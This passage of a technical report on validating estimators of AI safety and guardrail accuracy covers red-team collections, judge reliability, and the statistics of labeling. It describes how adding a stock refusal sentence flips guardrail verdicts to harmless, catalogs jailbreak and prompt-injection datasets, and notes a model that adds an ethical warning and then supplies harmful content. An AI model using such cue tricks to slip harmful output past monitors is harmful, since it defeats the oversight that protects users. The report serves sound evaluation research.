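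Gautam and colleagues claim only that the instrument is valid, in the sense that its scores reflect the target's behavior more than noise. They leave open whether the scores match real-world safety in a Norwegian agency. All the validation runs used one pack of eight Norwegian scenarios, and removing refusals creates only one kind of unsafe model. They say they still need to compare the scores with human judgment and try out deliberately bad instruments.

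The biggest gap for testing an estimator is that the size of the difference in safety is unknown. Everyone agrees that the altered model is less safe, but nobody has labeled its responses to find out how many are unsafe. The AUROC, like a rank correlation, can confirm only that the scores are in the right order.

A team could close this gap by labeling samples from both versions and mixing them. Suppose reviewers find that 2% of the ordinary model's responses and 80% of the altered model's are unsafe. If a share m of a dataset comes from the altered model, its unsafe rate is 2% + 78% × m, which is about 2.8% when m is 1% and 9.8% when m is 10%. After labeling the two sets of samples, the team can calculate the true rate for any mixture, including those with the low rates that matter in deployment.

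### Do the labels still hold?

Synthetic injection is valid only if the change does not alter the correct labels. Resampling always meets this condition. Translation and rewording may not, since a phrase that sounds like a threat in one language can be a joke in another. Added context can also change the correct label. For example, a question about a lethal dose may call for a different response once the prompt includes a hospital's treatment protocol.

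The only direct check on the labels is for people to read the changed items. Deniz and colleagues had two annotators review 200 of their generated items for each topic. Both annotators agreed with the intended label on 93.5% of harmful prompts and 99% of harmless prompts that sound risky. That leaves 13 of the 200 harmful prompts in dispute. If all 13 labels are wrong, the rate calculated from them could be off by up to 6.5 points, so a tester can't attribute a smaller error to the estimator.

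If reviewers check 200 items and find no wrong labels, up to 1.5% of the labels in the whole set could still be wrong (the 95% upper bound). That is fine for testing an estimator of a guardrail's accuracy, but it is too much when the true unsafe rate is 0.5%. In that case, reviewers should read all of the apparent failures and a random sample of the rest. They should also check each strength of rewording separately, because the strongest is the most likely to change the meaning.

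Using a judge model for this check is risky. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that researchers usually validate judges on fixed test sets, and that judges become less reliable when the attack, the model under test or the topic changes. An injected shift changes these things. Suppose the true unsafe rate stays at 2% however strong the rewording is, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags some safe ones. If its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 15% as the rewording gets stronger, the unsafe rate measured with the judge will rise from about 7% to about 17%. If that rate is used as the truth, an estimator that correctly showed no change will appear to fail badly.

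### Passing by surface cues

An estimator can also pass these tests for the wrong reason. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found an example in guardrails. In WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guardrails, 10,651 responses to harmful prompts contain a refusal, and none are labeled "harmful". In a second training set, 0.58% of the refusals are. A guardrail trained on such data can get nearly all of these cases right by treating refusal wording as proof of safety.

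Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a stock refusal sentence to harmful responses and changing nothing else. They tried three such sentences on nine guardrails. For WildGuard, one of the two guardrail families trained on these datasets, at least one of the sentences flipped the verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the responses. Three neutral sentences, such as a fact about geography, did so for only 0.7%. Two guardrails trained on data with more varied safe responses had rates of 5.6% and 4.9% for refusals, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

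Suppose a team estimates the unsafe rate by counting responses to harmful prompts that don't open with a refusal. The table shows how this would work for three invented models, with 1,000 responses each.

| | Refuses and gives no help | Refuses, then helps anyway | Helps at once | Estimated unsafe rate | True unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals removed | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 95% |
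| Next version | 750 | 150 | 100 | 10% | 25% |

The estimate is exactly right for the first two models, so the team would conclude that it tracks a known change in safety perfectly. It is 15 points too optimistic for the third. The removal of refusals can be detected entirely from refusal wording, so comparing models with and without refusals can't show whether an estimator measures harm or only counts apologies.

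The case in the third row also occurs in practice. Deniz and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, did worse on their new prompts than the 1-billion version (85.5% against 93.8%). In examples they read from a separate set of tests, the larger model added an ethical warning and then provided the harmful content in full.

The remedy is to vary the cue and the content separately. A tester can add a refusal to a harmful response, which should not change the estimate, and add a neutral sentence of similar length as a control. If the estimate moves much more for the refusal than for the neutral sentence, the estimator depends on the cue. The tester can also keep a response's opening but replace the harmful part with something harmless, which should change the estimate. The same test works for an estimator that relies on a guardrail's verdicts.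 WildGuard caught 67% of the unmodified harmful responses but would catch only about 30% with the most effective refusal sentence added, so the estimated unsafe rate would fall by more than half while the harmful content stayed the same.

### From artificial shifts to natural ones

A failure on an artificial shift is easy to interpret, because the tester knows what changed, by how much, and that the labels are still correct. If an operator expects that change in traffic, the failure is reason enough not to use the estimator. A success is harder to interpret, because the estimator may still do worse on other shifts, as MDE did when it went from corrupted images to paintings and sketches. Similarly, a success on translated prompts covers only the prompts someone chose to translate, and people who write in Hausa may ask about different things.

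Testers can make artificial shifts more realistic by combining them. For example, varying translation, added documents and the prevalence of abuse at four strengths each gives 64 combinations, and the prompt labels carry over to all of them. This could reveal an estimator that works under each change alone but fails when a new language is combined with more abuse. The 64 results would still come from only three kinds of change.

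Gautam and colleagues also found a natural difference that their validation can't explain. In a further experiment, Qwen3.5 models scored 21 to 45 points higher on English scenarios than on Norwegian ones, while Gemma 3 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian ones. The difference may be real. But the English and Norwegian scenarios also covered different topics, and the judge was itself a Qwen3.5 model, which may favor its own family's English responses. The test with removed refusals can't separate these explanations because it used only Qwen3.5 models and one Norwegian pack. Human labels on a sample of the transcripts in both languages could separate them.

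## What can be learned from red-team collections kept out of the estimator's tuning?

A red-team collection is a labeled set of prompts that people or programs wrote to make a model misbehave, often with harmless prompts for comparison. A tester can tune an estimator on several of these collections and check it on one left out of the tuning. Other people chose each collection's topics, wording and format for their own reasons, so the tester does not design the shift between collections. The drawback is that the tester does not know exactly what changed.

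### Holding out a whole dataset

For an estimator of a guardrail's accuracy, leave-one-dataset-out testing works like this:

1. Run the guardrail on K labeled datasets and record whether each decision was right.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Tune the estimator on the other K − 1 datasets. This includes choosing its prompt, its thresholds and any correction to its probabilities.
4. Run the estimator on the dataset that was set aside, with the labels hidden, and compare its estimate with the guardrail's true accuracy there.
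5. Discard the tuned estimator, set the next dataset aside, and repeat until every dataset has served once as the test.

Holding out each of the K datasets in turn gives K estimation errors. A random split is easier, but it puts records from every dataset in both the tuning and test sets, so the test contains no unfamiliar data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* shows how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score. Its classifiers separate malicious from harmless prompts using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. For three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

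The likely reason is that datasets are easy to recognize. A second classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset reveals the label. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the problem is not limited to those eleven.

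The table shows accuracy on the six datasets that come with their own test records. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Other records from the dataset used in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
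| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The drop ranges from 1 to 25 points, so a tester can't correct a random-split result by subtracting a fixed amount. The drop also depends on the model. With InjecAgent held out, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

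An estimator can take the same shortcut. If a guardrail misses most of the password prompts in Mosscap, the estimator can learn that the guardrail is usually wrong on prompts about the password. It would then do very well on a random split but have learned nothing useful for the next dataset.

### CorrectGuard

Faulkner and colleagues applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to a label-free estimator for guardrails. They used 13 public datasets with up to 6,000 records each, for a total of 46,505 records. Two datasets contain plainly harmful requests, one contains jailbreaks, four contain instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, one contains attempts to extract information, four are mixed, and one (OpenOrca) is harmless.

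They ran three open guardrails on every record and then built "correctness models", which see only the text and the guardrail's decision and predict whether the decision is right. They tried three kinds:

- Prompted models. GPT-5.4 reads an instruction and ten worked examples from the tuning datasets, then answers "correct" or "incorrect". Three versions differ in how the researchers chose the instruction and the examples.
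- Embedding models. A small neural network reads an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. One version gets only a noisy yes/no fingerprint of the embedding, for the strictest privacy settings.
- Fine-tuned models. Three open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters get further training on the tuning datasets.

The table shows how often the predictions were right, averaged with equal weight over the 13 held-out datasets. The first column is also the result of assuming that every decision is correct, and the numbers in brackets are gains over that result, in points.

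| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | Best prompted model | Embedding | Fingerprint | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% (+25.8) | 72.6% (+14.4) | 59.1% (+0.9) | 73.4% (+14.8) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% (+11.2) | 70.6% (+3.0) | 67.1% (−0.5) | 76.1% (+8.2) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% (+13.6) | 70.3% (+1.2) | 72.1% (+3.1) | 76.2% (+6.8) |

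The best prompted models therefore add 11 to 26 points. These gains are slightly inflated because they come from picking the best of three versions after seeing the held-out results, but the worst prompted version for each guardrail still added 8.5 to 23.7 points.

The gains vary widely across datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the best prompted model beat the "always correct" assumption on only 6 of the 13 datasets, so a few large gains account for most of the 11-point average improvement. For Granite Guardian, the prompted models gave no improvement on OpenOrca. Guardrails make few mistakes on harmless text, so "always correct" is hard to beat there. This is a concern because most ordinary traffic is also harmless.

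These gains probably arise because GPT-5.4 is better than a 2-billion-parameter guardrail at recognizing harmful text. If an operator reversed every guardrail decision that GPT-5.4 called wrong, the new decision would be right exactly when GPT-5.4's verdict was right, so Granite Guardian's accuracy would rise from 58% to 84%. GPT-5.4's advantage would also explain why the gain is largest for the weakest guardrail. An operator whose guardrail is already as good as the best available model should expect little from this method.

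### Ranking decisions

An estimator can also rank decisions by how likely they are to be right. Faulkner and colleagues tested this with the embedding and fine-tuned models, because the prompted ones returned a verdict without a probability. They divided the decisions in each held-out dataset into five equal groups by predicted probability. When Phi-4, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, supplied the probabilities, GPT-OSS-Safeguard's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one. In 9 of the 15 pairings of guardrail and model, accuracy rose from each group to the next higher one.

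An operator could use such a ranking to accept high-scoring decisions and send the rest to a stronger check. Across all records, the three guardrails were wrong on 33 to 44% of decisions. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could accept 37.5 to 52% of decisions with a 15% error rate among them. The fingerprint version was much worse. At a 10% error rate, it accepted 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and under 2% for the other two guardrails.

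The 15% is known only because the held-out datasets have labels. An operator without labels would have to use a cutoff score chosen on other data, and the error rate among the accepted decisions could be higher or lower than 15%.

### What the calibration error can't show

Estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy requires probabilities that are right on average, as well as a good ranking. Faulkner and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the decisions in each dataset into ten bins by predicted probability, then took the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of decisions that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin.

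The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206, for Phi-4 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The paper's text attributes this result to Phi-4 with Granite Guardian, but the table gives 0.230 for that pair. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against treating CorrectGuard's probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production, and describe it as a tool for ranking decisions and withholding doubtful ones.

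This is sensible advice, but the ECE doesn't show how wrong an estimate of overall accuracy would be. If a model is too confident in one bin and not confident enough in another, the two errors can cancel in the overall average. The ECE adds them up regardless of direction. In symbols, let n be the number of decisions in a dataset, n_b the number in bin b, conf_b the average predicted probability in that bin, and acc_b the share of decisions in it that were right. Then

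$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)\Big| = \big|\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}\big|$$

The right-hand side is the size of the estimation error on that dataset. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the MAE for this pair could be anywhere from 0 to 20.6 points.

Two hypothetical estimators show how much the cases can differ. Each predicts an 80% probability for 500 decisions and a 60% probability for another 500.

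| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, among decisions with a predicted 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Right, among decisions with a predicted 60% | 40% | 40% |
| ECE | 20 points | 20 points |
| Estimated accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Estimation error | 0 | +20 points |

Both estimators give higher scores to the decisions that are more often right, and they have the same ECE. But A's estimate of overall accuracy is perfect, while B's is useless.

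A similar limit applies to the prompted models. The share of decisions they judge correct is an estimate of accuracy, and its error can't exceed the share of their verdicts that are mistaken. Averaged over the datasets, that limit is 16 points for the best model with Granite Guardian, 21 with Qwen3Guard and 17 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The true error may be much smaller. With Granite Guardian, the best model found 72% of the wrong decisions, and 75% of the decisions it called wrong were wrong. When these two shares are close, the model misses about as many wrong decisions as it flags correct ones by mistake, so the two kinds of mistake mostly cancel in the count. But both shares are averages over datasets, and one kind of mistake may dominate on any particular dataset.

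A table with one row per held-out dataset for each pair of guardrail and correctness model would settle the question. Each row should give the guardrail's true accuracy, the estimate (the average predicted probability, or the share of "correct" verdicts) and the signed difference between them. It should also give the guardrail's average accuracy on the other 12 datasets, which is what an operator would report by assuming no change. Faulkner and colleagues also fitted three standard corrections to the probabilities on the tuning datasets but didn't report how they did on the held-out ones, so the table should include those results too. None of this requires new labels, and the 13 signed errors would allow the calculation for 13 shifts described earlier.

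### Selection, policy and overlap

Held-out collections have several weaknesses as stand-ins for new traffic.

Red teams often keep only the prompts that worked, which can make an accurate estimator look inaccurate. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and a guardrail misses 500 of them, 200 below ATC's confidence threshold and 300 above it. Another 300 decisions below the threshold are correct, so ATC counts 500 cases and estimates an error rate of 5%, which is right. If the red team publishes only the 500 prompts that got through, the guardrail's error rate on the published set is 100%, but ATC estimates 40%.

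Not every collection works this way. Mosscap contains 224,000 attempts to extract a password, across eight difficulty levels. A tester needs to know whether a collection includes failed attempts before using it to judge a predicted rate.

**Distance from real use.** Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that real users sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. Kaur cautions that the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, because the queries are ordinary use. Measuring that distance would require a large public corpus of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

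**Prevalence.** Collections that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless distort accuracy and can make some measures impossible to compute. The AUROC for a correctness model compares right decisions with wrong ones, so it is undefined on a dataset where the guardrail was always right. Faulkner and colleagues leave such datasets out, so their average AUROC may cover fewer than 13 datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* instead pools the predictions from all held-out datasets. This makes the AUROC computable, but a classifier can score well partly by telling attack collections from collections of emails and trivia questions.

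Differences in labeling rules between collections can greatly affect guardrail scores. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested guardrails on standard safety benchmarks and then under custom policies, such as a ban on tax advice or a game setting that permits slurs. On the standard benchmarks, WildGuard and AEGIS 2.0 had almost equal average F1 scores of 0.832 and 0.837. Under the custom policies, AEGIS 2.0 scored 0.832 but WildGuard fell to 0.688. An estimator could be accurate for both guardrails on every standard collection and still miss this drop.

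A held-out dataset may not be entirely new. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that 10.5% of its prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and all of these copies were harmless. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate this leak, contrary to the paper's claim, because the copy in the other dataset stays in the training data. Holding out a dataset also doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 was trained on it before release.

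Some datasets also appear to share a source. In Faulkner and colleagues' reference list, three of the 13 datasets (BIPIA-code, Spikee and PIGuard) link to the same Hugging Face page. If the links are right, holding out any one of the three leaves two related datasets in the tuning data. *When Benchmarks Lie* warns that leave-one-dataset-out results look too good when datasets share a method of construction.

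AdvBench, OpenOrca and the Deepset prompts date from 2023, and HarmBench and WildJailbreak from 2024. Developers may have trained newer models on these prompts or close variants, so a new model may refuse nearly all of them. An estimator that always predicts "no failures" would then pass the test.

### New attack or new dataset?

When an estimator fails on a held-out dataset, the cause could be an unfamiliar kind of attack or an unfamiliar format. An operator needs to know which, because people regularly invent new attacks, whereas some format differences exist only between research datasets.

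One way to find out is to hold out every dataset of the same kind at once, and compare the result with holding out a single dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports both for its malicious-prompt classifier on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of prompt | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with all datasets of that kind held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
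| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy falls by 26.5 points for harmful requests, where the two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are similar, so training on one helps a lot with the other. It hardly changes for jailbreaks and hidden instructions, where training on other datasets with the same kind of attack helped almost not at all. This suggests that switching datasets was already about as hard as switching attacks.

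Accuracy also differs greatly between collections of the same kind. With one dataset held out at a time, the classifier caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. So neither result is enough to conclude that the estimator works on harmful requests in general.

A full test would cover four combinations:

| | Familiar attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
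| **Familiar dataset** | Split each dataset at random | Hold out one kind of attack from every dataset |
| **New dataset** | Hold out one dataset and keep others with the same attack | Hold out every dataset with that attack |

If the estimation error is large only in the right-hand column, the estimator has trouble with new attacks. If it is large throughout the bottom row, the cause is probably format, source or labeling policy.

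The 13 datasets of Faulkner and colleagues don't allow this comparison for jailbreaks. Only one consists purely of jailbreaks, so holding it out changes both the dataset and the type of attack, unless the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks. It also isn't always clear which datasets belong together. Faulkner and colleagues classify LLMail, a set of attacks sent by email, as an attempt to extract information, while *When Benchmarks Lie* classifies it as hidden instructions.

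### N-GLARE

Researchers can also use red-team results to check a safety score that doesn't look at a model's responses. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, feed a model recorded conversations and read its internal activations just before each reply, without generating any text. They first find the region the activations occupy during harmless conversations, then measure the angle at which the activations turn away from it during a jailbreak attempt. They compare these angles with those from harmless conversations, from direct harmful requests, and from the same jailbreak attempts with a standard refusal inserted as the reply. A model scores higher if its jailbreak conversations look clearly different from the harmless ones and stay distinct from the refused ones throughout.

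For the comparison, Lin and colleagues gave each model a red-team score, averaged over 21 testing protocols with more than 7,000 test cases. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings of models agreed. They report strong agreement, nearly perfect within some groups of models, at less than 1% of the cost of red-teaming. The abstract reports more than 40 models, but the appendix lists 36.

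The appendix gives reason to doubt the result for the full set. Beside each model's red-team score, it lists two values that, judging by the column headings, are the parts N-GLARE averages into its final score. For 34 of the models, tau between that average and the red-team score is only about 0.1, which is hardly distinguishable from no relationship. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest N-GLARE score of the 34 but the third-highest red-team score. The close agreement may therefore depend on which models are included.

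The ranking of models also depends on which attack conversations are used. When Lin and colleagues replaced one attack dataset with another, the average tau between the two rankings was 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs switched order.

In another experiment, they trained a model to be safer or less safe and tracked the score during training. They describe the score as an early warning, and it did change before the refusal rate in most runs. But in one comparison with the unsafe rate, the score changed first in 45% of runs and second in 48%.

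N-GLARE's ranking, like any ranking, does not give a failure rate. The test also compares different models on the same attacks, but an operator usually wants to know how one model's failure rate changes as its traffic changes.

### The evidential ceiling

A red-team test often ends with no harmful responses at all. Kaur works out how much such a result can prove. Suppose a model's harm rate, the chance that a prompt produces a harmful response, is either p, which would be too high, or a smaller value r × p, which would be acceptable. For n independent prompts, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − rp)ⁿ in the second. The ratio of the two is

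$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}$$

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is too harmful by Λ₀. Suppose r = 0.5, so the acceptable model is half as harmful as the unacceptable one, and the test uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If p is 1%, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and the odds fall by a factor of about 14. If p is 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the odds fall by less than a quarter.

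Kaur calls the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds, for a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. Suppose a developer can afford at most N_max independent prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less. That is possible only if the harm rate is above roughly

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}\,(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful response in 72,000. Below this rate, 100,000 clean responses would not halve the odds. The table shows the boundary for other standards with r = 0.5.

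| A clean result should cut the odds by a factor of | Boundary with 520 prompts | Boundary with 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.0014% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.0046% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.0092% |

The right factor depends on how much worse it is to deploy a harmful model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and the odds are even before the test, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. Reaching that factor takes 914 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,203 at 0.1%, and 92,096 at 0.01%.

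Kaur also argues against dismissing red-team tests altogether. If the harm rate in question is fairly high, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger above that rate.

With no failures on 520 red-team prompts, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%. Estimates of 0.5% and 0.01% are both consistent with this result, so the collection can't show which estimator is better. The result also doesn't limit the harm rate in ordinary traffic unless the tester assumes some connection between the prompts and that traffic.

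All of these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, but many collections contain families of prompts built from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts.

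Whether the tester counts prompts or responses also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%), with five responses sampled for each prompt. If each of those four prompts had between one and five harmful responses and the others had none, between 0.24% and 1.2% of responses were harmful. An estimator of the unsafe rate predicts the share of responses, so it could be off by a factor of five and still seem to agree with the published number.

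Skilled red-teamers can partly get around the ceiling, because the strength of the evidence depends on how well a test distinguishes harmful models from acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of harmful models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is harmful by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence either way. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because the attackers choose each prompt in response to the last answer.

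Developers can measure a campaign's success rate against harmful models by running it on a model they know is unsafe, such as one whose refusals have been removed. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report this rate.

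## What can be learned by labeling deployment records afterward?

Retrospective labeling is the most direct way to test a label-free estimate. An operator stores a period's traffic, writes down the estimate for that period, and then has people label some of the stored records. Unlike the other substitutes, this method uses the real shift, because the records come from the same users, languages and topics that the estimate was about. But the labels arrive late, so they show how the estimator did on past traffic, and current traffic may already be different.

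### The procedure

1. Store the records. Each one needs the prompt, the response, the guardrail's decision, and the versions of the model, guardrail and policy in use at the time.
2. Freeze the estimate. The team records the number, the period it covers and the code that produced it before anyone labels anything.
3. Draw a random sample from the records that the estimate covers.
4. Label the sample under the written policy, without showing the labelers the estimate or the guardrail's decisions.
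5. Compute the true rate from the labels, with its margin of error, and compare it with the estimate.

The team also has to fix the rule for what counts as unsafe before it sees any labels. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score 1,040 responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The unsafe rate is 4.6% if scores of 3 and above count as unsafe, but 1.3% if only a 5 does. A team that chose the cutoff after seeing the labels could make an estimate of either 1.3% or 4.6% look exactly right.

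### How many records to label

Suppose that the true unsafe rate is 0.2% and the team wants to measure it to within half its value, so between 0.1% and 0.3%. With 95% confidence, this takes

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times p\,(1-p)}{(p/2)^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.002 \times 0.998}{0.001^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

random labels. The table shows the number for other rates at the same relative precision.

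| True unsafe rate | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 |
| 0.2% | 7,700 |
| 0.05% | 31,000 |
| 0.01% | 154,000 |

Each of these samples contains about 15 unsafe records on average, and the precision depends on that number. If the team finds 15 in 7,700, a more exact calculation gives a range of 0.11% to 0.32% for the unsafe rate.

Estimates of 0.15% and 0.25% would both pass this test. The labels can show that an estimate of 0.05% or 1% is wrong, but they can't distinguish a good estimator from a mediocre one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The 7,700 labels also give only one measurement of the estimator's error, for one month. A year of monthly tests would take about 92,000 labels and give twelve measurements.

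The records to be labeled have to be chosen at random, because the labels on some records do not determine the labels on the others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about auditing model outputs. If a team labels 7,700 of 100,000 records and finds 15 unsafe ones, then based on the labels alone, the total number of unsafe records could be anywhere from 15 to 92,315. Only random selection makes the larger totals improbable.

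User complaints are a poor substitute for labeling a sample of records. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. They found only a weak correlation between this share and confirmed user reports. One reason is that people don't report content they went looking for, and someone who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions probably won't report it either.

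### Labeling only what a judge flags

Most of the 7,700 labels go to harmless conversations, so teams are tempted to label only the records a judge model flags. Suppose 200 of 100,000 records are unsafe and the judge flags 300.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 99,620 | 99,700 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Labeling the 300 flagged records shows that 40% of the flags are right, which is the judge's precision. It does not reveal the 80 unsafe records that the judge missed, and the labels would be the same if the judge had missed 800.

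Labeling a small sample of the unflagged records doesn't help much. A random sample of 1,000 contains 0.8 unsafe records on average, and 45% of such samples contain none. Even if a sample contains none, up to about 300 could have been missed, so the total number of unsafe records could be between 120 and 420.

With a larger check, the team can estimate the total number of unsafe records to within 100 by labeling all 300 flagged records and about 3,100 random unflagged ones. This takes about 3,400 labels, compared with 7,700 before for the same precision. The team needs fewer labels because the judge finds 60% of the unsafe records, and it would need more with a worse judge.

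Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea. Each post's chance of entering the daily sample depends on how many views it had and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant keeps every post's chance above zero. The estimate weights each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten posts. The risk scores decide only which posts to label, so bad scores widen the margin of error but do not bias the estimate.

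A single low-risk record that turns out to be unsafe can distort the method's estimate. In a set of 100,000 records, one that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled would count as 1,000 records and raise the estimated rate by one percentage point. When the estimate rises suddenly, Pinterest therefore labels the same posts again and sends the ones that affect it most to experts.

Wan and colleagues measured what flagged-only labeling would have missed. They ran 520 harmful requests with an automated attack on each of two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One person labeled all 1,040 responses, flagged or not, and found 48 to be unsafe. The table compares four automatic evaluators with these labels.

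| Evaluator | Responses flagged | Share of flags that were right | Unsafe responses missed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a guardrail | 65 | 69% | 3 |
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 60% | 7 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 33 | 82% | 21 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 58 | 22% | 35 |

HarmBench's classifier missed 44% of the unsafe responses, seven times as many as Llama Guard 3. But a team that labeled only flagged responses would conclude that HarmBench's classifier was the best of the four, because it had the highest precision.

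*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the largest of these labeling projects, has the same limitation, because people rated only what one judge had flagged. Its 6,642 labels show how often that judge's flags were wrong, but not how much the judge missed.

### Who labels the sample

The researchers made 2,370 of the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and people hired through a labeling platform made the other 4,272. The hired labelers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. The researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. That agreement is good for this kind of work, but a 5% error rate would be a serious problem in a random sample where 0.2% of the records are unsafe.

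A team with this many records to label might use a judge model instead. In the same study, four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under test and the topic. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma-27B. These were hard cases because one judge had already flagged all of the responses, so accuracy on ordinary traffic should be higher. But the variation across models and topics is a problem for retrospective labeling, where the records come from new models and topics.

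Adding more judges did not solve this. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the people.

The data from Wan and colleagues show what happens to an unsafe rate when a judge's verdicts replace a person's.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate by the human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| By HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| By OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

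The classifier was nearly perfect on the older model but reported less than half the true rate of unsafe responses on the newer one, missing mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation service flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the person considered safe, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. An estimator that gave the correct 5.0% for Llama-3 would look too pessimistic if the classifier supplied the labels and too optimistic if the moderation service did.

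These human labels are uncertain, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one reference rather than as the truth. For example, the annotator could tell whether a piece of code would work but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against 596 responses, each labeled by three people. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. By the published counts, about 45% of the responses were harmful. The last column is calculated from that share, precision, and recall.

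| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful share according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
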